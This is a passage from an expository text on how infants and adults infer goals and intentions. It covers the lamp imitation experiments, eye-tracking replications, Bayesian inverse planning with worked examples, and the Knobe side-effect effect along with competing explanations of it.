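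The table gives the percentage of infants whose heads touched the lamp or came within ten centimetres of it. It also includes a later experiment by Király and colleagues.

| Experiment | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | – | 73% |
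| Beisert and colleagues, smileys on the table | 53% | – |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores the infant | 29% | 44% |

The result with the familiar blanket is a serious problem for the 2002 explanation, because these infants had even more opportunity to see that the adult could not use her hands, yet most of them copied her. It is also a problem for motor resonance, because her posture still did not match theirs. The result with the smileys is weaker evidence, since 53 per cent does not differ significantly from either of the original conditions. Beisert and colleagues say that their findings rule out the rational explanation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of 14 or 15 infants, where one child changes the result by about seven percentage points.

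Király and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the 2002 study, agree that the original explanation was inadequate. Both copying the head touch and not copying it counted as evidence that infants were rational, so no result could have refuted the explanation. The researchers' new account adds the theory of natural pedagogy, in which eye contact and being called by name lead infants to expect that an adult is about to teach them something.

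On this account, infants assume that a demonstration is relevant to them if the adult has addressed them. If the adult's hands are occupied, efficiency explains why she uses her head, and infants learn only that touching the lamp turns it on. If the adult's hands are free, efficiency cannot explain the head touch, so infants conclude that people are supposed to turn on the lamp with their heads. Children have to learn many such conventions, including eating with cutlery when fingers would be easier.

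The theory predicts that infants will copy selectively only when the adult communicates with them. Király and her co-authors tested 69 infants. Some sat across the table from an adult who called their name and made eye contact. Others played with a parent about two metres away while the adult used the lamp without looking at them. Whether the adult's hands were free affected imitation only when she had addressed the infant. Infants watched the demonstration for about as long in each condition, which counts against the idea that those who did not imitate had paid less attention.

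The infants' copies were also inexact. Of the 28 who imitated, only three touched the lamp with the forehead. Others used the mouth, nose or cheek, as if they had learned that the head should touch the lamp but not exactly how. Király and colleagues argue that direct motor copying should have produced closer matches. In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infants but stopped just above the lamp, so it did not light up. Only one of 14 infants imitated her. When the lamp did light up, 69 per cent imitated a week later with the adult present and 50 per cent with her absent. The difference was not significant, so the infants were probably not copying just to please her.

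This reply improves on the original theory but does not answer every objection. The infants whom the adult ignored sat farther away and were tested by someone else, so communication was not the only difference between the groups. More importantly, Király and her colleagues did not repeat the condition with the familiar blanket. The adult's hands were also occupied in that condition, so their theory predicts little imitation, but 73 per cent of the infants imitated her. Until someone explains that figure, the lamp experiments are weak evidence that infants judge efficiency. The looking-time experiments with barriers do not depend on the lamp experiments.

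### Where infants look before the hand arrives

Infants may look longer at an unexpected event without having predicted anything. Eye-tracking can show whether they predict, because it records where they look during an action. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds who had seen a hand grasp one of two objects looked ahead to the same object after the two had swapped places.

Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, could not replicate this finding. One study tested 144 participants in five experiments with 12-month-olds, and the other tested 104 participants, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. The studies used human and non-human agents, and one experiment was a direct replication of Cannon and Woodward's. Infants looked along the path the agent had taken before, and did not look ahead to the old object in its new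 place in any of the experiments.

Sirois and colleagues tested 30 nine-month-olds on a version of Woodward's task. In the original, the hand always reached for the new toy by the old path and for the old toy by the new path, so a preference for the familiar location could be mistaken for surprise at a change of goal. To separate the two, they showed infants all four combinations of old and new toys and paths. Infants looked at the four test films for about the same length of time. When the hand took the familiar path, they looked more at the familiar location, whichever toy was there.

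The researchers then gave the infants' pupil measurements to seven teams, each of which used its own method. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the infants' pupils should have widened when the hand reached the new toy if they saw this as a change of goal. No team found a pattern that fitted goal attribution. Two found nothing significant, and the others disagreed about the details, though the most common interpretation was that infants reacted to a new path, especially one leading to the old toy.

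These were seven analyses of the same 30 infants, so they are not seven separate failed replications. Another 32 infants started the study but did not provide usable data, and some teams had to exclude more than half of the remaining 30. Infants saw each test film only once, and the hand started from a different position than in Woodward's experiment. Ganglmayer and colleagues' study is stronger evidence because it was larger and used several kinds of display.

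These results count most strongly against the view that infants associate a reach with a particular toy and use the association to predict the next reach. They are compatible with a simpler association, in which infants expect a hand to move as it did before. The results are also hard to explain by simulation. Csibra and Gergely suggested that simulation evolved to anticipate other people's actions, and infants of 11 or 12 months have experience grasping toys, so if they simulate, they should be good at anticipating someone else's grasp.

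These experiments count less against teleological reasoning, mainly because they hardly test it. With no obstacle in the way, a straight reach is an efficient way to get to either toy or either place, so infants cannot use efficiency to work out which one the person wants. Csibra and Gergely also expected this kind of reasoning to be too slow for predicting actions as they happen. To test it, researchers would need to remove a barrier and record whether infants look toward the new, shorter path before the agent sets off.

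## How can a goal be calculated from an action?

Assuming that people act efficiently rules out many goals, but it rarely leaves only one. If the woman in the garden sets off along the path to the left of the hedge, she may be going to the gate, to a bench, or to the gate after a stop at the bench. Goals that include intermediate stops are a particular problem, because an observer can explain any route perfectly by adding enough stops to the plan.

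The difficulty also depends on how many goals the observer considers. Csibra and Gergely suggest that an animal that cares only about a few rewards, such as food and shelter, can check the result of an action against a short list. People have no such list because they can treat almost any state of affairs as a goal. Predicting an action from a known goal is no easier. Someone who knows that a friend wants coffee cannot deduce what she will do first, because many actions could eventually lead to coffee, including planting a coffee bush.

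Inverse planning finds the most probable goal when several are possible. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. The observer starts from the action and, for each possible goal, estimates how likely a person with that goal would have been to act that way and how likely the goal was to begin with.

### The calculation for one walk

Bayes' rule combines the answers to these two questions:

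P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw anything. To find P(action | goal), the observer needs an assumption about how people choose between the available actions:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, so an action becomes less probable as its cost rises. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more likely she is to choose the action with the lowest cost.

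Suppose the gate and the bench each have a prior of 0.5. Going to the gate takes 6 units of effort by the left path and 8 by the right. Going to the bench takes 9 by the left path and 5 by a direct one. The woman takes the left path. If she is going to the gate and β = 1, the left path has a weight of exp(−6), or 0.00248, and the right path has a weight of exp(−8), or 0.00034. Dividing the left path's weight by the sum of the two gives the probability that she would go left. The table shows the same calculation for the bench, followed by Bayes' rule.

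| Probability of | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The left path, if her goal is the gate | 0.00248 / (0.00248 + 0.00034) = 0.88 | 0.223 / (0.223 + 0.135) = 0.62 |
| The left path, if her goal is the bench | 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00674) = 0.02 | 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.287) = 0.27 |
| The gate, now that she has gone left | (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.98 | (0.62 × 0.5) / (0.62 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.70 |

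The woman takes the same walk in both columns, but her going left is weaker evidence in the second that she is going to the gate. If she were going to the bench, she would hardly ever take a path that costs 9 instead of 5 when β is 1, but she would do so about a quarter of the time when β is 0.25.

The prior matters more when the agent is unreliable. If the woman goes to the bench nine days out of ten, the gate has a prior of 0.1. After she goes left, the gate's probability rises to 0.84 with β = 1, but only to 0.20 with β = 0.25.

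The result also depends on paths she did not take. If a fallen tree blocks the direct path to the bench, she has to go left to get there. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability that her goal is the gate then falls from 0.98 to 0.47, although her walk looks the same.

### Comparing the calculation with people's judgments

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgments follow this kind of calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a circle, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals, with a wall in the way. The film stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, a straight step carried a penalty of 1 and a diagonal step about 1.41, and the choice rule applied to each step rather than to a whole path.

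Participants took account of routes the circle could have taken but didn't. When it went round a solid wall, they thought two goals on the far side were about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one of them and the circle still went round it, they thought that goal was less likely, because the circle would probably have gone through the gap to reach it.

Baker and colleagues also wanted to know what sort of goals people have in mind. In their example, a woman walking down a street stops and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be off on her next errand. They built a model for each possibility and compared all three with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

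| Model | Experiment 1: goal at the moment the film stops | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, pursued with some error | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most routes pointed to the same goal throughout. It failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. For example, people who had seen the circle go round a wall with a gap in it rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while under the simple rule the two were almost equally likely. People therefore seem to use the whole route, though this conclusion rests on a small share of the films.

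In the third experiment, 23 people saw routes to a goal and then predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. They expected it to pass through a particular spot again if it had gone well out of its way to do so before, especially from several starting points. A single small bend did not lead them to expect this. Bayes' rule explains these predictions if complicated goals have lower priors, because an observer should then infer an extra stop only if it explains much of the route. For the same reason, an observer would not infer a stop at every bend in the woman's walk.

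These correlations are impressive, but parts of the method made a close fit easier. The researchers told people that the circle was an agent and, in the first two experiments, marked its possible goals. They also chose the value of β that best matched the ratings, and for the best model it ranged from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third. No single model fit best in every experiment, which Baker and colleagues call a puzzle. Averaged ratings also can't show that any one person weighs the goals as the model does, let alone that people calculate exponentials.

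The results also don't show that people attribute beliefs. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as a way to infer mental states, but the models they tested use only the goal, the action and the surroundings, as Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance does. These models treat the agent as though it could see everything. A fuller version would include what the agent has had the chance to see.

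### Why she goes out at all

So far, we have assumed that the woman wants to get somewhere. In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people also consider how much she wants to get there. On their account, observers assume that an agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, which is the expected reward minus the expected cost. If being at the gate has a reward of 10 for the woman and the walk has a cost of 6, the utility is 4. If sitting on the bench has a reward of 7 and the walk there has a cost of 5, the utility is 2, so she should go to the gate even though the bench is closer. If every plan has a negative utility, she should stay at home.

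Observers can then work backwards from a choice to the reward. If the woman pushes through thorns at a cost of 20, the gate is probably worth more than 20 to her. If she strolls there at a cost of 1, it might be worth 2 or 200. Refusals are more informative when the cost is low. If she won't walk a few steps to the gate, she can't care much about it, but refusing to go through thorns leaves open how much she cares. The formal version replaces "−cost" in the earlier rule with "reward − cost", and an observer can use it to estimate reward and cost together. For example, the model can watch an agent take one route across a map with two kinds of ground and two parcels to collect, and estimate which ground is easier to cross and which parcel the agent values more.

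Children make some of these inferences. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, yet the children tended to say it preferred crackers. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. One puppet liked crackers more and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

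*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often, but with more effort for one than the other. In the videos, as MIT's *How badly do you want something* describes them, a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. They couldn't have based this on which goal it reached more often, since it had reached both equally often. The three experiments varied the effort through the height, width or steepness of what the agent had to cross, so the infants were probably not responding to just one of these features.

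Some of the other evidence that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite has weakened, including the lamp experiment and infants' preference for helpers over hinderers. They acknowledge that researchers still need to separate length, time and energy to find out whether infants have a general idea of how demanding an action is.

Adding rewards makes the theory more flexible but also harder to refute. If the woman takes the long way to the gate, an observer could decide that the short way is harder than it looks, or that she enjoys the walk. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that people normally treat actions as undesirable in themselves and outcomes as rewarding, and look for a reward in the action itself only when that assumption can't explain the behaviour. Without a restriction like this, an observer could make sense of any behaviour by assuming a suitable reward.

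### When the movement itself is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, tested when people make this exception. A movement could be the goal of any action, but there are countless possible movements, so each one has a very low prior probability of being the goal. The paper compares this to a computer that prints 16 and 64. Both numbers are even, but people are more likely to think it prints powers of two, because that rule allows fewer numbers.

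The same reasoning applies in the garden. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to the idea that the woman simply wants to walk the exact route she takes, and 0.99 to the idea that she wants to reach the gate. If she takes the left path, which has a probability of 0.88 for someone going to the gate, the probability that she simply wants to walk that route stays at about 0.01. But if she circles a pond three times, and only one person in ten thousand would go to the gate that way, that probability rises to 0.99.

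In the first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For 26 of them, the film included coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said that he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 49 per cent said that Tim intended the movements themselves, and 32 per cent named an outside goal, such as jumping to see over something. Most of those who named the movements expected Tim to keep to the same pattern (84 per cent), but those who named an outside goal did not reliably expect this (58 per cent).

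People also had to think Tim was moving on purpose. When he was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people said the movements were his intention. The researchers also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check that people weren't just describing the film for lack of a better answer. Nobody said it was his movements.

A third experiment tested whether people see movement as the goal because the action changes nothing. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. Nobody who saw only this named the movements as his goal. When he jumped towards the box, away and then towards it again, 40 per cent did, although he finished in the same place in both versions. People therefore seem to see movement as the goal because the route is inefficient, not because the action has no result. Still, about half the people who saw Tim jump back and forth named a goal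 beyond the movement, such as teasing the box, so people will apparently accept quite an odd goal before they conclude that there is none.

### What if she is acting from habit?

Someone acting from habit may have no current reason for the route she takes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' account omits habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether observers consider them. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest way home either twice or eight times. A shorter route then opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94 per cent predicted that he would take the new route, compared with 86 per cent of those who had seen eight.

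Real commuters may be less flexible. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the short cuts that became available. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants that the commuter might have formed a habit, and the participants' predictions depended on how many days he had been taking the old route. The number of days made no reliable difference to another group's predictions when the question didn't mention habit. Even so, once people learned that the commuter had ignored the short cut, about half used words such as "habit" or "routine" to explain it.

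People expected habit to play a bigger part in a story about a door. A man starting a new job hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average answer was 83 if his door knobs at home turned clockwise, and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In a later experiment, where his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. Participants also thought he was more likely to turn the knob the wrong way if he was distracted.

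Lowering β cannot account for these answers, because even an agent with a β of zero turns the knob each way equally often, so the prediction cannot fall below 50. People who answered 33 expected a particular mistake rather than general unreliability. They may have been thinking of a habit, as Gershman and colleagues conclude, or they may have thought the man would forget the warning and act sensibly on a false belief. When participants chose an explanation for the mistake, 32 of 41 said he was used to turning knobs that way, but the only other options were an accident and a wish to trap his colleague.

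Habit also partly excuses a mistake. When the jammed door trapped a colleague all day, participants blamed the man less if he had the matching habit from home (48 out of 100) than if he did not (69). The researchers suggest that a mistake seems harder to prevent when it follows from habit.

The word "habit" can also mean something closer to a lasting interest. A participant in *Theory of mind on demand*, whose best friend had enrolled in many courses, inferred that the friend had a habit of "learning". A goal could explain why someone enrolls in many courses, but not why someone turns a knob the wrong way.

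### Helping as a goal about someone else's goal

If a neighbour cuts a gap in the hedge that lowers the cost of the woman's walk from 6 to 3, he raises her utility by 3. To see this as help, an observer must first work out her goal and then treat her utility as part of his reward. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases like this. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether young children understand helping in this way.

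They first showed 12-month-olds a character who had to go the long way round a wall to reach a strawberry, unless a helper cleared a shorter path. The infants then saw two test films. The table gives the average looking times of 24 infants in each experiment. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a value above 1 favours the hypothesis that infants noticed the difference between the films, and a value below 1 favours the hypothesis that they did not.

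| Test films | Looking at the expected action | Looking at the unexpected action | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper opens the shorter or the longer path | 17.8 s | 20.8 s | 0.54 |
| Helper moves an obstacle that is in the way or one that is not | 16.4 s | 15.9 s | 0.11 |
| Character takes the direct path or a detour | 10.0 s | 17.3 s | 324 |

The first result is weak evidence either way, because the figure is close to 1 and opening either path helps. The second is more of a problem for the theory, because moving an obstacle that blocks nothing doesn't help, yet the data were about nine times more probable if infants saw no difference. The third result makes it unlikely that the films were too confusing, because infants clearly expected the character to go straight to the strawberry. But keeping track of a second character is harder, and Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues conclude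 only tentatively that infants struggle with this idea of helping.

They then tested 64 three-year-olds over video calls. When the children could help a character reach an apple by moving one of two rocks, they did not reliably choose the rock that opened the shorter path. They chose it 59 per cent of the time with one apple and 45 per cent with two. But the character could not reach any apple until the child moved a rock, so either choice helped.

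The children did better when they had to say which of two other characters had helped. They chose the one who opened a shorter path 61 per cent of the time when the other had moved an irrelevant rock, and 64 per cent when the other had blocked the way. Both results were above chance by the study's 89 per cent intervals, but the first was only just above, and a conventional 95 per cent interval would probably have included chance. About half the children at first said that both characters had helped when one had moved the irrelevant rock, but only four of the 64 did when one had blocked the way. Three-year-olds may therefore understand that making someone's task harder isn't helping before they reliably understand that helping has to make it easier.

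## Does the outcome change what people think was intended?

According to the five-part concept of intentional action, a side effect is never intentional, because the agent had no desire for it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that most people do call a side effect intentional if it is bad. He concluded that he and Malle had been too hasty in 1997, when they wrote that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about.

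### The chairman and the environment

Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

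The result does not depend on how people feel about companies. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sent a squad to the top of a hill and cared only about taking it. When he knew the order would move his soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally. When he knew it would move them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he did so intentionally.

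People also blamed the agents for the bad side effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) much more than they praised them for the good ones (1.4). Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional (correlation 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference between praise and blame might explain why people called the bad side effects intentional more often than the good ones, but the correlation alone cannot show which judgment comes first.

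People answer differently when the question contains the noun "intention". In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe gave 63 people a story in which the chairman either harmed or helped the environment, and asked some whether he did so intentionally and others whether it was his intention to do so. Most said that he harmed it intentionally, but few said that harming it was his intention. The gap was wider when the philosopher Hugh McCann asked the same people both questions, with 80 per cent saying that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 12 per cent saying that it was his intention.

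English speakers may expect "intention" and "intentionally" to apply to the same actions because one word derives from the other. In Hindi, the adverb for "intentionally", *jaan-bujhkar*, comes from *jaan*, "to know". Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, gave the stories to 61 Hindi speakers. If the root guided their answers, they should have said that the chairman helped the environment *jaan-bujhkar*, since he knew he would. They mostly denied it, much as English speakers do. The participants were students in South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, so the study is a better comparison of languages than of cultures.

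The table gives the percentage of people who answered yes to each question. The last row comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which presented the stories to 2,295 people drawn at random from the German population.

| Question about the chairman | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? (Knobe's first study) | 82% | 23% |
| Did he do it intentionally? (Knobe's later study) | 87% | 20% |
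| Was it his intention? (Knobe's later study) | 29% | 0% |
| Did he do it *jaan-bujhkar*? (Hindi) | 75% | 14% |
| Did he know (*jaan*) that it would happen? (Hindi) | 80% | 90% |
| Did he do it intentionally? (German sample) | 90.5% | 7.5% |

### How well the result holds up

Knobe's effect is larger and easier to replicate than most in psychology. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat his study, both successful. One of them, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a standardised difference of 1.75 between the stories, compared with 1.45 in the original.

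The German study found the effect in people other than students and park visitors, and found that its size varied between groups. The gap between the two stories was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people whose families had long lived in Germany. It was 7 points smaller among people who belonged to a religious community and 11 points larger among managers. Personality made no difference. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They infer that no single explanation can be true of everybody, but the data don't require that conclusion. People could all reach their answers in the same way and still differ in how wrong they think it is to harm the environment, or in how they understand the word "intentionally".

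At least one study clearly failed to replicate the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote eight stories about harm and eight about help, and gave each to 26 Iranian students. Groups of 26 are large enough to reveal a difference as large as Knobe reported, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. Either the new stories lacked something that the chairman's story has, or these students judge side effects differently.

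### Morality as part of the concept

In Knobe's own explanation, the chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories. He knows what will happen and doesn't care. People still give different answers, so they must be considering something else. Because the stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad, Knobe concludes that moral judgment is part of how people decide whether an act was intentional.

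Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, contrasts this with the view that people try to work out each other's minds as a scientist would, and that moral feelings only interfere. He points out that people who disagree about how bad it is to harm the environment also disagree about whether the chairman harmed it intentionally. The effect also occurs with other words, such as "decided". People tend to agree that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment but deny that he "decided" to help it. They generally do not agree that he "intended" to do either.

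Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* describes a later version of the theory, in which moral judgment sets a threshold on a scale of attitudes from strong reluctance, through indifference, to strong desire. People expect a decent chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment, so if he is indifferent, he is closer to desire than he should be, and they call the harm intentional. They expect him to want to help the environment, so the same indifference falls short of the threshold, and they call the help unintentional.

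Critics dispute the premise that both chairmen have the same state of mind. When asked, people say the first chairman wanted to harm the environment more than the second wanted to help it. If so, people may be looking for a desire when they judge intention, as the five-part concept implies. To test this, Steve Guglielmo and Malle wrote a third story in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. People rated his desire to help at 3.67, about the same as the original chairman's desire to harm (3.55). Yet only 56 per cent said the delighted chairman helped intentionally, while 87 per cent said the original chairman harmed intentionally. Cova reports that later studies found the same.

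The result suggests that desire doesn't explain the whole effect. It also shows that desire matters a good deal, since 56 per cent is more than twice the share who usually say that the indifferent chairman helped intentionally. Knobe's threshold fits both findings because it depends on both what the agent wants and what he ought to want.

The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects more generally that calling an act intentional describes the agent's frame of mind, not the values of whoever is judging. Cova adds that people are usually surprised when they first hear about Knobe's result, even if they share the intuitions. They would not be surprised unless they expected morality to be irrelevant. But people can be wrong about how they use their own words. The students who defined intentional action in 1997 did not mention skill either, and then relied on it in their judgments.

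### Blame and the choice of words

Another explanation is that people first decide the chairman deserves blame and then choose their answer about whether he acted intentionally to fit that judgment. This would require that they want to blame him, think denying intention would excuse him, and want to blame him strongly enough to override their real view of what he did.

There is some evidence for the first and last of these. *The good, the bad and the intentional* (Jones, 2009) reports an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people were more likely to blame a speeding driver for an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for them. In another experiment, by Dorit Kliemann and colleagues, people who knew that someone had behaved unfairly in the past were more likely to say he had caused a bad outcome intentionally.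 These results suggest that a poor opinion of someone can affect what people think he did and meant.

In one version of this explanation, disgust at the chairman makes people see an intention that wasn't there. However, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area crucial for such emotional responses, still show the effect. This doesn't rule out a less emotional wish to hold the chairman responsible as the cause.

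The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offer a version based on conversation. In ordinary talk, "he didn't do it intentionally" is an excuse, so people avoid saying it about someone they blame, whatever they think was in his mind. Knobe tested this without using the word "intentionally". People give reasons only for intentional actions, so it sounds wrong to say that a man tripped "in order to" get a beer. Knobe therefore asked 77 people to rate how one of two sentences sounded, from -3 (wrong) to +3 (right). "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits" averaged 0.6, and the same sentence with "helped" averaged -1.

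Calling a sentence odd doesn't excuse anyone, so politeness about blame doesn't easily explain the difference. However, 0.6 is close to the middle of the scale, so people didn't find the sentence especially natural, although on Knobe's view they should have.

The German data bear on the second requirement. Of the 1,152 people who read about the harm, 110 said it was not intentional, yet they still rated the chairman's blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. The rest rated it at 5.3. So at least some people see no contradiction in blaming him for something he did not do intentionally. But they are a small and unusual minority, and the other 90 per cent may well feel the pressure to call the harm intentional, which this minority resisted.

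Guglielmo and Malle think the question itself is at fault. They rely on the finding in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* that people separate "knowingly" from "intentionally" when they can choose between descriptions. When people can only answer yes or no, "no" would suggest that the chairman harmed the environment by accident, which is plainly false, so they say yes as the less misleading answer. Later experiments asked people what they had taken the question to mean. Those who read about the harm often thought it asked whether the chairman acted knowing that harm would follow, while those who read about the help took it more literally, as asking whether he set out to help.

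This explains the high figure in the harm story well, but it explains the results of McCann's questionnaire less well. The questionnaire included a second question, which let people say that harming the environment was not the chairman's intention. Most of them said so, and then still said that he harmed the environment intentionally. They still could not answer "knowingly", so the experiment is not conclusive. And even if people understand the question differently in the two stories, we still need to explain why a bad side effect makes them think of knowledge and a good one makes them think of purpose.

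### Norms and costs

The philosopher Richard Holton explains the difference by an asymmetry between intentionally breaking a rule and intentionally following one. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule breaks it intentionally. Someone who does what a rule requires follows it intentionally only if the rule guided him, so that he would have acted differently had it required something else. The first chairman knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment, while the second conforms to a norm in favour of helping it but would have started the programme anyway. If people judge the side effect by whether the chairman intentionally broke or followed the norm, they should call the harm intentional but not the help, as they do.

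Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, think the effect is a rational use of evidence. Most people follow norms most of the time, for all sorts of reasons, so seeing someone follow one reveals little about him. Someone who breaks a norm reveals more, because he must have had a reason that outweighed it. The norm need not be moral, since the effect also appears when a change to a manufacturing process has the side effect of making a product fall short of an industry standard for its colour. In another story, a chairman raises profits in one branch of a company at the expense of another. People say he harmed the second branch intentionally, although they do not think he did anything bad. Both results are hard to explain if only moral badness matters.

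Norms can't fully explain these judgments either. Edouard Machery asked people about a customer who wants the largest drink in the shop and has to pay a dollar extra for it. People say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though he wasn't trying to spend more and broke no norm. Machery's explanation is that people call a side effect intentional if the agent accepts it as a downside of getting what he wants. On this account, people call harm to the environment intentional, but not help, because only the harm is a downside.

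It matters who has to regard the side effect as a cost. Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow tested the view that the agent has to, using a story about a terrorist who finds a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans. He wants them to die, but his son is also in the club. After much thought he defuses the bomb, knowing that this will save the Americans and believing it wrong to save them. He therefore regards saving them as a cost, yet in one study by Cova only 23 per cent of people said that he saved them intentionally.

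Hindriks replies that the terrorist, unlike the chairman, is not indifferent to the side effect. On his account, an agent brings about a side effect intentionally if he believes that it is a reason against acting and goes ahead without caring. The chairman presumably knows that harm to the environment is a reason against his programme. The terrorist cares that he is saving Americans and regrets it. The account fits the terrorist case and relies only on the agent's mental states, as Hindriks wants. Cova tested it in two further studies and concluded that it should be abandoned, though he thought that later theories could keep its insight.

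People also see a harm as more intentional when the agent's reasons don't justify it. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) found this in three experiments with 660 participants. The chairman's only reason is profit, which may be part of why people see the harm he causes as intentional.

### An act that depends on an attitude

In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) try to explain all of this without adding morality, norms or costs to the concept. On their definition, an agent did something intentionally if the agent's attitude towards it caused it, in the way that attitudes normally cause things. They define an attitude as how much the agent values an outcome, from very negative to very positive, so indifference is an attitude too.

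Attitudes normally have their effects through a decision, and the last condition excludes odd cases in which they don't. In one, a king's advisers read his wishes from a sensor on his head and build the bridge he wants without telling him. In another, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. The king and the climber each wanted the outcome, and wanting it caused it, but neither brought it about intentionally because neither decided on it.

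The rest of the explanation depends on how people think about causes. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people say that the lightning caused it. According to Quillien and German, this is because people imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and some alternatives, such as a day without lightning, come to mind more easily than others, such as a day without oxygen. People also tend to imagine others behaving as they should. After a collision at a crossroads, they picture the driver who ran the red light stopping, and seldom picture the other driver staying at home.

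In the chairman's case, people readily imagine him with the attitude he ought to have. If he had properly objected to harming the environment, he would have rejected the programme, and the harm would not have happened. His indifference therefore affected the outcome, and people say that he did the harm intentionally. In the other story, a chairman who properly wanted to help the environment would still have started the programme. The environment would have benefited whatever he thought, so his attitude did not cause the benefit.

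The same reasoning applies to the terrorist. If he had been glad to save the Americans, as he should have been, he would still have defused the bomb. His hostility to them didn't change what he did, so people deny that he saved them intentionally.

Quillien and German tested the definition in six studies. In the first, 195 people read 19 statements about a woman called Anne, such as that she was sweating or that she stole a pound of peaches. Half rated how intentional each thing was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The two sets of ratings were closely correlated. Another study found a side-effect effect in judgments about causes too. People were more willing to say that the chairman's attitude caused the harm than that it caused the help. In a further study, the definition implied that the two judgments would differ, as they do for the king,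 and they did.

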